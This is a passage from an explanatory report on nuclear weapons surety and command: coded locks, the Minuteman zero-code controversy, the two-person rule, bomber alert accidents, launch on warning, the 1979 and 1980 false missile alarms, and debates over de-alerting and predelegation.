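Guards and search teams are therefore part of the same protection. A lock that holds for a day gives excellent protection at a base with troops nearby, but much less if nobody notices the theft for a week. The Department of Defense's security standard requires forces to deny access to a weapon and, if that fails, to regain control immediately. The Department of Energy has separate plans for recapturing a weapon still inside one of its sites and recovering one that has left.

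### The fear of a disarmed force

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the military's objection at Holifield's hearing. He accepted that locks were useful in some areas, but said that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous". He did not want American forces left with weapons they could not use because a nuclear explosion had destroyed a headquarters or a communications link had failed. He warned that a device introduced too hastily could leave the country "disarmed in effect".

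Holifield shared this concern. His committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Although the committee had helped to start the programme, it thought Kennedy's order went too far. It wanted locks on weapons stationed among foreign forces, but saw no need to risk delays on American ships.

Wiesner answered part of the objection. He expected that a code could reach a unit wherever an order to fire could, and any real control over the weapons already required such an order. Suppose an order has a 90% chance of reaching a unit. If the code is sent separately and has an independent 90% chance of arriving, the unit receives both only 81% of the time. If the code is in the same message as the order, the figure stays at about 90%. The lock then barely reduces the chance that the unit can fire when ordered, provided that the unit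 would have waited for an order anyway.

Lemnitzer's objection is much stronger for a unit that the government wants to be able to fire after losing contact, such as one whose commander has predelegated authority. If the headquarters holding the code is destroyed, a lock makes that unit fail-safe instead of fail-deadly, whatever the commander's instructions.

Wiesner's remedy was to release the codes to the field if circumstances demanded it. This restores readiness but removes the locks' protection during a crisis or battle, when his third purpose required it. Releasing the codes early also means deciding before anyone knows whether the headquarters will survive.

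The military eventually saw an advantage in the locks. During a crisis, commanders could spread locked weapons over more places, making the weapons harder to destroy or capture, without giving every unit the ability to fire them. The locks were meant to prevent unauthorised use ("never"), but they also helped keep weapons available for authorised use ("always").

### The Minuteman codes

Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons sent to NATO commands but not the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. Officials soon considered locks for the Minuteman too. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists an August 1963 paper titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman".

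Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally ensured that the Minuteman force had such locks. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that Strategic Air Command (SAC) installed the locks but set them all to 00000000, and that the crews knew it. When Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told McNamara this, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

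Blair had served underground from 1972 to 1974. According to the National Park Service, he was responsible for ten Minuteman missiles and a backup for 40 more. By his account, the launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero. He believed SAC worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about locks getting in the way of a wartime order.

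In 2014 the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had ever been eight zeros. The Pentagon replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition shows a panel with eight small code wheels, to be set at 00000000 under normal conditions. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on the panel. The launch checklist had no step for entering another code first. The 1978 edition added that step because SAC had replaced the panels. Crews now had to enter a code that arrived with the launch order, and could not launch the missiles without it.

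The most important evidence is SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes. It says SAC needed to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres to end their "independent launch capability". This confirms that before the change, the crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles.

It is less certain that the code itself was eight zeros. The 1973 manual says that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that enabled the missiles. The zeros may therefore have been only the position of the wheels, while the panel stored a different code. That would make the Air Force's denial literally true, though Blair and other former crew members remember the zeros as the code. Either way, the lock did not restrain the crew, because the code was already in the room.

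The locks became effective in 1977, and SAC's history links the new panels to a programme called Rivet Save. SAC wanted fewer crews to save money. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. With only one officer awake, it needed another protection against an unauthorised launch. After leaving the Air Force, Blair had pressed it to activate the locks for a different reason, as a protection against terrorists.

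### Submarines

In 1990 the crew of an American ballistic-missile submarine could still launch without a code from outside. The Navy had a stronger argument against locks than the Air Force did. Radio contact with a submerged submarine is difficult, foreign troops never guard its missiles, and a thief would have to capture the vessel. The Navy instead relied on a procedure that required several keys and much of the crew, so one officer could not launch alone, although enough of the crew acting together could.

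The Navy added a coded control to its submarines during the 1990s, finishing by about 1997. A key needed for launch is kept in a safe, and nobody aboard knows the combination, which arrives with the launch order. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, crews of submarines, land-based missiles and strategic bombers now all need a code from outside to use their weapons. This requirement gives the president firmer control over the submarines, but a crew that never receives the code cannot fire.

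British submarines, by contrast, have no PALs of any kind, according to *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019). Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, attributes this to the "last resort" policy, under which a captain may have to follow a letter from the prime minister after an attack has destroyed the government. He infers that each submarine carries all the information its crew needs to launch.

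Lemnitzer's objection is most persuasive for a country like Britain. Britain normally has one submarine on patrol, and the country is small enough that a single large attack might kill everyone able to send the submarine a code. A lock would then disable the entire surviving deterrent.

Britain controls its submarines through people and procedures. Two authorised operators handle a firing message at every stage after it leaves the prime minister. Aboard the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, check that the message is genuine. They decode it using two separate sets of cryptographic material. These checks make it very hard for one person to send or act on a false order, but they offer less protection if a captain and the necessary officers agree to launch without an order.

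### What each control assumes about insiders

U.S. Air Force doctrine lists permissive action links (PALs) alongside personnel screening and the two-person rule. The services use all three together because each relies on a different assumption about the people near the weapons.

| Control | Assumption about insiders | How it can fail to stop misuse | How it can block a valid order |
|---|---|---|---|
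| Coded lock | Anyone at the weapon may be disloyal, but those who control the codes are not | Someone at the weapon already has the code | The code is missing or wrong |
| Two-person rule | Two people will not conspire, and each can recognise a wrong action | The two agree to act, or one deceives the other | One is absent, injured or unwilling |
| Personnel screening | Signs of unreliability appear before a person does harm | Someone hides the signs or changes between checks | Too few approved people are available |

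The two-person rule requires each person to understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A second person who watches without knowing the correct procedure does not satisfy the rule.

If 1 person in 1,000 were willing to misuse a weapon, and everyone's intentions were independent, both members would be willing in only 1 random pair in a million. But colleagues on long shifts may become friends or share a grievance, and a senior officer may persuade a junior one. The true figure could then be much closer to 1 in 1,000.

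Crews also break the rule for ordinary reasons. Blair says Minuteman officers slept on duty long before SAC allowed it, and that the Air Force ignored this. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2005 two missile officers allegedly took home classified parts they had said they had destroyed. The parts were obsolete devices for detecting tampering with launch equipment. Neither case involved an attempt to launch, but in each, two people may have broken a rule together.

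Screening is meant to keep unreliable people away from the weapons. Officials investigate a candidate's background, review medical and personnel records, check qualifications and hold an interview. They reassess the person periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard. Screening can reduce the number of dangerous insiders, which also makes a conspiracy less likely. But officials have to predict behaviour from limited evidence, whereas a lock works the same way whatever the crew is thinking.

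A lock still depends on trust in the people who write and send the orders. Blair told Burr that two Minuteman crew members could once have written a complete and valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force. If he was right, a lock that opened for any valid order would have given little protection against two such crew members.

Information about the locks can also be dangerous. The Department of Energy (2010) restricts information that would significantly help an adversary to cause an unauthorised detonation or to prevent authorised use, and calls the restricted categories Sigma 14 and Sigma 15. The Department of Defense bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from serving on a two-person team that can reach a weapon. This rule applies even to people who have passed every check, and separates the knowledge from access to the weapon in case a trusted specialist becomes disloyal.

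An insider can also attack the "always" side, by corrupting a code or component so that a weapon will not work when properly ordered. The Department of Energy's 2026 order calls this "denial of authorized use" and requires protection against it, including against malicious parts from suppliers. Because locks give such a saboteur another target, the order also requires officials to check whether each new control harms other parts of surety and to record the trade-offs they accept.

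## Keeping forces ready to launch

Coded locks and safety switches protect individual weapons, but they don't stop an enemy from destroying those weapons on the ground. Bombers at an airfield and missiles in silos are exposed because the enemy knows where they are. A government can hide its weapons in submarines, or it can move or launch them before an attack arrives. Moving or launching them must happen within minutes, so crews and machines have to be ready all the time. That readiness makes retaliation more certain, but it also exposes weapons to more accidents and gives leaders less time to check whether a warning is true.

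### Bombers kept in the air

For much of the 1960s, Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, a practice known as airborne alert. The best-known programme was Chrome Dome. On its northern route, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs left Plattsburgh in New York State, flew round Canada to Thule in Greenland, and returned by a route east of Greenland. Tankers refuelled the bombers in flight.

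The flights protected the force against a surprise missile attack on its airfields. A Soviet missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the first warning radars would have given about 15 minutes' notice. Bombers already in the air did not depend on that warning, and their crews could still turn back if it proved false. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, SAC flew as many as 75 of these missions a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that about a fifth of SAC's planes had been aloft at all times, so the flights had evidently impressed the Soviet leaders they were meant to deter.

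One bomber also monitored the base at Thule, where the United States had a large missile warning radar. It flew a figure-of-eight overhead at 35,000 feet. If the radar's signal stopped, the crew could tell commanders whether an attack had destroyed the base or a communications link had failed.

The number of flights determined how often accidents happened. If one flight in 3,000 ended in a crash, for example, four flights a day would produce a crash about every two years, and 75 a day would produce one every 40 days.

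### Palomares and Thule

On 16 January 1966, a B-52 left Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina with four hydrogen bombs and flew to a point near Turkey, where it circled. During its third refuelling the next day, it collided with the tanker above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven of the eleven airmen on the two planes died.

Three bombs fell on land and one in the sea. The high explosive in two of them detonated when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up. They sent about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. The Navy recovered the fourth bomb on 7 April, and the Pentagon showed it to reporters to reassure the public.

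The military played down the danger in public. Weaver quotes one statement from the period that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible", and thinks such assurances made people believe the weapons were safer than they were. In the Goldsboro accident five years earlier, a single switch had prevented one bomb from causing a nuclear explosion.

In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed ending the flights. He argued that the warning radars were now fully working, that missiles had made the airborne bombers redundant, and that stopping would save $123 million a year, according to doc.surf's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash*. SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides settled on a smaller force of four bombers a day. SAC kept using one of them to watch Thule without telling civilian authorities in the United States.

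On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of the bomber assigned to Thule. The crew tried to reach the base but had to abandon the aircraft, and one of the seven men died. The B-52 crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway. Fire destroyed all four bombs, and plutonium contaminated the ice. American and Danish teams removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water, together with debris. The Black Vault's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 Crash with 4 Hydrogen Bombs on Board* notes that the teams could not account for the secondary stage of one weapon, the part that supplies most of a hydrogen bomb's yield.

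If the bomber had crashed into the base, it might have knocked out the radar. Commanders would then have lost, in a single accident, both the radar and the aircraft they relied on to find out why the radar had gone silent. That would have looked much like the start of an attack.

McNamara's case against the airborne alert flights, based on military need and cost, had only reduced them. A second accident on allied territory stopped them, and Weaver writes that the programme ended permanently the day after the crash.

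The State Department later studied both accidents for lessons. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) describes the department's 1985 history. In the history's foreword, Colonel Michael Seaton treated overseas deployments as a "fact of life" that always carried some risk of an accident. He thought the damage to national security would depend largely on how well the American and host governments handled the emergency.

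### Bombers kept beside the runway

The alternative was ground alert beside a runway. This removed the risks of long flights and mid-air refuelling, but crews still had to practise leaving in a hurry.

On 8 December 1964, bombers at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana were taxiing during an alert exercise. Nobody had ordered or suspected an attack. A B-58 came up behind another aircraft just as that aircraft increased its engine power. According to the Department of Defense's account, which Donnell reproduces, the jet blast, the ice and the B-58's own power as it turned onto the runway caused it to slide off the taxiway. Its landing gear hit a concrete manhole box, and the bomber caught fire. Parts of all five nuclear weapons aboard burned. The contamination stayed close to the crash, and crews later removed it.

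Ground alert also made the force depend more on its warning system. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980) explained that better warning had allowed SAC to bring its bombers down from airborne alert. A "necessary consequence", he wrote, was that SAC had to raise the bombers' alert status on any indication of a missile attack, however unlikely the indication later turned out to be. SAC no longer ran the steady risk of crashes that came with airborne alert, but it now had to react suddenly to alarms, some of them false.

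### The argument over launch on warning

Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and come back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so its owner has to choose between launching it on a warning and leaving it in its silo to face the attack. Some officials saw this difficulty before the United States had many missiles. During the "missile gap" scare around 1960, a planning study for the National Security Council called it "essential" to avoid responding to a false warning by launching missiles that could not be called back. The National Security Archive (2019) published the study in a collection of declassified papers.

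In 1962 the Air Force told President Kennedy that its first 20 Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could all launch within 30 seconds. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapon development, argued for warning satellites because they would allow launch on warning. A witness recalled that McNamara was furious and told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

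The main alternative to speed, as McNamara's remark implies, is a force that can survive an attack and still retaliate. A country with such a force does not need to act on a warning. But surviving forces cost money, and Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate. By 1968, SAC's planners judged firing on warning "politically unacceptable" but thought it was the "best military answer" to one threat, a barrage of submarine-launched warheads exploding above the silos to stop the Minuteman missiles from leaving.

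In 1970, Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who was deeply worried about Soviet missiles, said launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but admitted that vulnerable silos might force the United States into it. Harold Brown, who later became defense secretary, thought an attack on the silos would look risky and unattractive to Soviet planners if they believed the silos might be empty when their warheads arrived. He wanted the United States to be able to launch on warning, but not necessarily to commit itself to doing so.

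By 1979, the Carter administration had added such an option to the war plan. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, wanted to cancel it. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also pointed out that the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later. His superiors kept the option. In 1981, President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning said that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure how it would respond.

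Officials often called launch on warning "launch under attack", and during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically. Some analysts distinguish between them. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) defines launch on warning as requiring evidence from only one kind of sensor, such as satellites, and launch under attack as requiring it from both satellites and radar. Requiring both catches more false alarms, but the second kind of evidence takes time to arrive.

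### From detection to the president's decision

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate by Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American warning system worked in stages at the end of the 1970s. The centre of the system was the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD shared warnings with SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland.

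The following timetable is for an attack by land-based missiles. It combines the senators' sequence with warning and launch times from the Archive's documents. All times are approximate.

| Minutes after the Soviet launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors, and duty officers at the command posts hold a missile display conference |
| Next few minutes | If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in senior officers, and bomber crews may start their engines |
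| By 15 | Radars detect the warheads in flight, which gives a second, different kind of evidence |
| After that | If the threat persists, a missile attack conference brings in the president |
| 23 | Last moment to order a launch, if the missiles need 7 minutes to get clear |
| 30 | The first warheads arrive |

A 1975 RAND study estimated that Minuteman missiles would take 7 minutes to reach a high altitude after the president's decision. If the radars report at minute 15, officials have 8 minutes to compare the evidence, reach the president, describe the options and get an answer. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reckoned that the president himself would have 3 to 7 minutes.

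The president may have even less time than this. Analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas calculated that decoding and sending the order would take 4 minutes, and that the crews would need another 11 to carry it out. On those figures, the president would have to decide at minute 15, just as the radar evidence arrived. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, disagreed, saying that launching took 3 minutes at most. This difference could determine whether a president had any time to wait for a second sensor.

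Missiles from a submarine near the coast removed the choice. An early radar network gave between three and seven minutes' warning, no longer than RAND estimated it would take to get the Minuteman force clear. The missiles could also destroy command posts and the radars. In 1970, a Pentagon review panel doubted that any president could be sure an attack was in progress until nuclear explosions confirmed it.

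### How sure a president would need to be

The president is weighing the harm of launching when there is no attack, *F*, against the harm of waiting when there is one, *W*. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real.

If the president launches, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the president waits, it is *p* × *W*. Launching is the better choice only if waiting has the higher expected cost:

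*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *W*)

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the president should launch when an attack was more likely than not. If a mistaken launch were nine times as bad, the threshold would be 90%, and if it were 999 times as bad, 99.9%.

*F* is enormous, because a mistaken launch would kill vast numbers of people and probably bring a real attack in return. *W* is easier to overestimate. It includes only what a quick launch would have saved, chiefly the missiles in the silos and whatever they could have achieved. It excludes the deaths caused by the incoming warheads, because launching the missiles does not stop them. The loss counted in *W* may be small compared with *F* if submarines can still retaliate, but it is much larger if the silos hold nearly the whole force.

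War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* uses similar reasoning against the option. If an attack were genuine, the United States would retaliate anyway, so the option would lead to extra decisions to launch only when the warning was false. This is persuasive about whether the country would respond, but a response after the attack might use fewer missiles. Supporters of the option can reply that an enemy who expects a weaker response is more tempted to attack. Their argument applies before any alarm, when the ability to launch may deter an attack. Once an alarm has sounded, deterrence has either worked or failed, and the president has only the losses in the formula to weigh.

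### What an alarm is worth

The threshold is useful only if someone can estimate *p*. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* explains that this is difficult because sensors can miss an attack or report one that is not there, and there is very little evidence about how often either would happen. Bayes' theorem combines a sensor's error rates with how likely an attack was beforehand.

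Suppose the chance of an attack in any hour is 1 in a million, or about one attack a century. Suppose also that a satellite system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious false alarm in any hour. That is about one false alarm a year, the rate a White House analyst in 1969 expected from the new warning satellites.

In a billion hours there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would report 990 of them and also produce about 100,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 990 ÷ 100,990, or about 1%. It is this low, even though the sensor is very good, because attacks are so rare.

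If a radar with the same error rates were added, and its errors were independent of the satellites', both systems would report about 980 of the 1,000 attacks. Only 1 in 10,000 of the satellites' false alarms would coincide with a false alarm on the radar, leaving about 10. When both systems report an attack, the probability that it is real is 980 ÷ 990, or 99%.

Suppose that 1% of the satellites' false alarms come from a fault that also affects the radar's report, such as an error in a computer that handles both. That adds about 1,000 double false alarms. The probability of a real attack falls to 980 ÷ 1,990, or about 49%. If the shared fault causes 10% of the false alarms, the probability falls to about 9%.

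| Evidence | Probability that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 99% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 49% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 9% |

The McDonnell Douglas analysts assumed that false alarms in different systems were independent, and called the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measured different things "infinitesimal". That may be fair for the sensors, since a natural event that looks like a rocket's heat to a satellite is unlikely to look like a group of warheads on radar. But the assumption does not cover the computers and cables between the sensors and the people reading the screens.

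The result also depends on the political situation. If a severe crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000 an hour, an alarm from the single satellite system would have about a 50% chance of being real, instead of 1%. A false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis because there is more reason to believe it, even if the equipment is no more likely to fail.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

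Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Over those 18 months, officers held another 147 conferences to examine detections that might have threatened North America. Natural sources of heat can look like a rocket motor, and a sensor that ignored every doubtful signal might miss a real launch. The warning system's designers therefore faced their own always/never problem, and they accepted many small false alarms to avoid missing an attack.

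Few of these conferences went any further. The senators list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 and say that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

| Date | What the system reported | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A submarine-launched missile | A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass missile attack | Simulated attack data entered the live warning system |
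| 15 March 1980 | A missile that might reach the United States | A real Soviet training launch of four missiles, one on an unusual path |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A faulty chip in a communications device |

The November alarm looked the most like a real attack. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The data came from software that simulated an attack, so the pattern made sense, and it appeared at SAC and the Pentagon as well as at NORAD. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls press reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. The software was there to test NORAD's computers, and its output had "inexplicably" moved onto the live display. NORAD's commander later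 acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly what had happened.

The test data were a shared fault, in the terms of the Bayes example. Several command posts saw the same attack because they all depended on the same computer, so the agreement between their screens was no evidence that the attack was real. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, which was evidence against an attack.

The alarm of 3 June began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later, more. When SAC called NORAD, officers there saw no missiles. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screen was showing submarine-launched missiles. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Officers at every post had concluded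 within minutes that the reports were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different screens showed different things.

NORAD continuously sent the other posts a test message to check its communications lines. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear. The faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. On 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it produced another false warning. SAC's crews started their engines a second time, though the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers handled this warning without another threat assessment conference.

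Brzezinski nearly woke President Carter on one of these nights. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of the national security staff, Odom phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. In 2012 the Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) puts it on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because Odom wrote that he had listened to the Pentagon's warning conference that night and found it "eerie".

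GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that after these incidents the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate facility for testing software, so that nobody would need to run simulated attacks on the live system. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and gave its officers a display of what they were sending to others. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's reports with direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers. That check delays an alert slightly in order to avoid some false ones. In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring.

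People disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because trained people had recognised the errors and only they could order a response. GAO thought the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, told colleagues that such alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the complacency about them.

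Senators Hart and Goldwater are right that several steps remained before any launch. But the officers also had sensors that plainly showed nothing, and no crisis made an attack seem likely. Scott Sagan has pointed out that the same faults could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation. The senators also worried about the "always" side of the dilemma, asking whether officers busy tracing the source of false data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

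### Attempts to calculate the risk

*Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compares four policies: launching after the first impact, after an assessment of the attack, under attack, and on warning. For each, it calculates the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the country could not respond because its command system had failed or the attack had destroyed its weapons. Policies later in the list give a warning system's errors more influence but leave less of the force exposed to destruction. Both probabilities matter to the choice, because counting only accidental strikes would always support waiting, while counting only failures to respond would always support speed.

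Barrett and colleagues focused on mistaken launches by the United States or Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an event. In their model, a mistaken launch happens only if there is a false alarm, officials take it seriously enough to involve the leader, and the leader decides to launch. They took the rate of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983.

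| Assumption | Average estimate per year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm could cause a launch at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| A false alarm could cause a launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. In the first row, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. Much of the uncertainty comes from the last step, since no leader has ever faced the decision. The model starts by treating every probability as equally likely, so if an event has never happened in *n* opportunities, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten alarms without a launch, for example, it would give a 1 in 12 chance of a launch at the next one, which a sceptic could reasonably call far too high. The analysts acknowledge that the method also has an odd effect. Each false alarm looks more dangerous if there have been fewer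 of them, because there is less evidence that people handle them well.

The absence of a mistaken launch is only weak evidence against the estimate, because a constant risk of 2% a year would give about a 45% chance of getting through 40 years without one. Barrett and colleagues expect that they overestimated some probabilities, but their model also leaves out many ways a mistaken war could start. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to the exact figures.

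The model is more useful for comparing remedies, especially those that give leaders more time. It assumes that the time needed to recognise a false alarm varies around an average, *y*. If leaders have time *w* to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−*w*/*y*). If *y* is 2 minutes and *w* is 4 minutes, that chance is about 14%. Doubling *w* to 8 minutes cuts it to about 2%.

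One way to gain this time is to keep missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The median risk in the model would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries did this and each believed the other had, and to 0.5% if only one did. Neither country would have to make its own missiles slower to launch.

### The case for and against de-alerting

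De-alerting means making missiles unable to launch quickly, for example by storing the warheads separately or removing a part that takes hours to replace. A false alarm would then be over long before anyone could act on it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, argues that taking American and Russian weapons off "prompt-launch" postures would give leaders more time. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called for removing as many weapons as possible from "hair-trigger status", according to the National Security Archive. Barack Obama later called for reducing the role of launch under attack. Neither changed the posture of the Minuteman force as president.

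The main objection is that rivals could race to put their warheads back on their missiles in a crisis. If each needs 24 hours and one starts six hours earlier, it will have missiles ready to launch six hours before the other. Each side therefore has a reason to start early, and each may interpret the other's preparations as the first step of an attack. Keeping warheads off missiles could thus raise the risk in a crisis, even though it lowers the risk at other times. Crews would also be handling nuclear warheads in a hurry, which makes mistakes more likely.

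The objection is much weaker if a country would gain little by finishing first. With enough submarines hidden at sea, a country could retaliate even if its silo missiles still had no warheads attached, so a rival with a six-hour lead could not disarm it. This works only if the submarines stay ready and out of reach and leaders trust the communication links to them, and it does not help a country that keeps most of its force on land.

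Verification is another difficulty, because each country would want proof that the other had taken its missiles off alert and could not secretly put them back. Barrett and colleagues give this as a major reason why governments have not adopted many of the proposals. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, suggested that each country take its missiles off alert part of the time without revealing when, so an attacker could never choose a safe moment to strike. In Barrett and colleagues' model, if both countries did this half the time, the risk would fall by about half. Neither country would see the other racing to return to alert, though they also could not confirm that the other was taking its missiles off alert.

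Governments could also keep the missiles on alert but change the plan for using them. Another War on the Rocks article proposes a posture of "decide under attack", which would replace a rushed choice based on an uncertain warning with a more deliberate decision. Because the missiles would already be on alert, a crisis would not start a race to re-alert them. But a leader could abandon the policy in a moment, and the pressure to use vulnerable missiles would remain.

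The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the dispute as a tension between the risk of deliberate nuclear use and the risk of accidental use. Supporters of prompt launch worry more about an enemy who thinks an attack might succeed, and supporters of de-alerting worry more about a faulty warning. The threshold rule suggests that both sides might support measures that let more weapons survive an attack, such as submarines that are hard to find and a command system that still works after the first explosions. These measures make waiting less dangerous, so a president can demand better evidence without weakening deterrence. De-alerting silo missiles is safer once such measures are in place than as a substitute for them.

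### Alert levels in the mid-2020s

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 2,100 nuclear warheads were on high alert in January 2025. All of them were on ballistic missiles, and nearly all belonged to the United States or Russia.

In 2025, the United States had submarines on patrol and about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos. Its bombers had not been on routine nuclear alert since 1991. Russia also keeps missiles ready to launch promptly. In October 2018, President Vladimir Putin described a policy of striking back once Russia's warning system had confirmed an attack. The National Security Archive reads this as a strong sign of a launch-on-warning posture.

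China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, accepting a slow response in exchange for tighter control, but that is changing. The Stockholm institute thinks China may now keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. It also described Chinese work on "early warning counterstrike", which is close to launch on warning. Because the silos' locations are known, China has the same reason to be able to launch quickly that the United States had in the 1960s. It may soon become the third country whose leaders have to judge within minutes whether a warning is real.

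## Who can launch when leaders cannot be reached

A nuclear attack might kill or isolate the one person with authority to order a response. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that a president caught in Washington would have to choose between commanding the forces until the attack killed him and trying to escape.

Letting several people order a nuclear launch gives an enemy less to gain from attacking the leader. But as Feaver said of predelegation, it also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

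Suppose a surprise attack has a 50% chance of killing or cutting off any one person who can launch the weapons. With a single leader, the state loses its ability to retaliate half the time. With five people in different places, whose risks are independent, it loses that ability only about 3% of the time. But if each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of using the weapons without permission, having five people raises the yearly risk of unauthorized use to about 5 in 10,000. As with switches in parallel, a shared cause can also defeat the backups. If all five people work in the capital, one explosion might kill them all, and the state would have five times the risk of unauthorized use for almost no gain.

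Under assertive command, leaders keep the ability to fire for as long as possible, which makes the force fail-safe. Delegative command gives that ability to lower-ranking officers, which makes the force fail-deadly.

The choice depends partly on what a government wants its weapons to do. Narang observes that states planning to use nuclear weapons only after suffering a nuclear attack often prefer assertive command. A state that relies on nuclear weapons to stop an invasion may want officers near the border to be able to fire even if they cannot reach the capital. Domestic politics also matters. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) attributes assertive command mainly to leaders' distrust of their own armed forces.

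Permission to fire is different from the ability to fire. Before 1977, Minuteman crews were physically able to launch their missiles but did not have permission to. A commander can also have permission to fire but be unable to because the weapons are locked.

### When commanders gain the ability to fire

Narang came to think that sorting states into assertive and delegative was too rigid, including in his own earlier work. Every state hands over the ability to fire at some point, so he sorts them by when they do it.

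| When the ability passes down | Narang's examples | Main danger | Basis for the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
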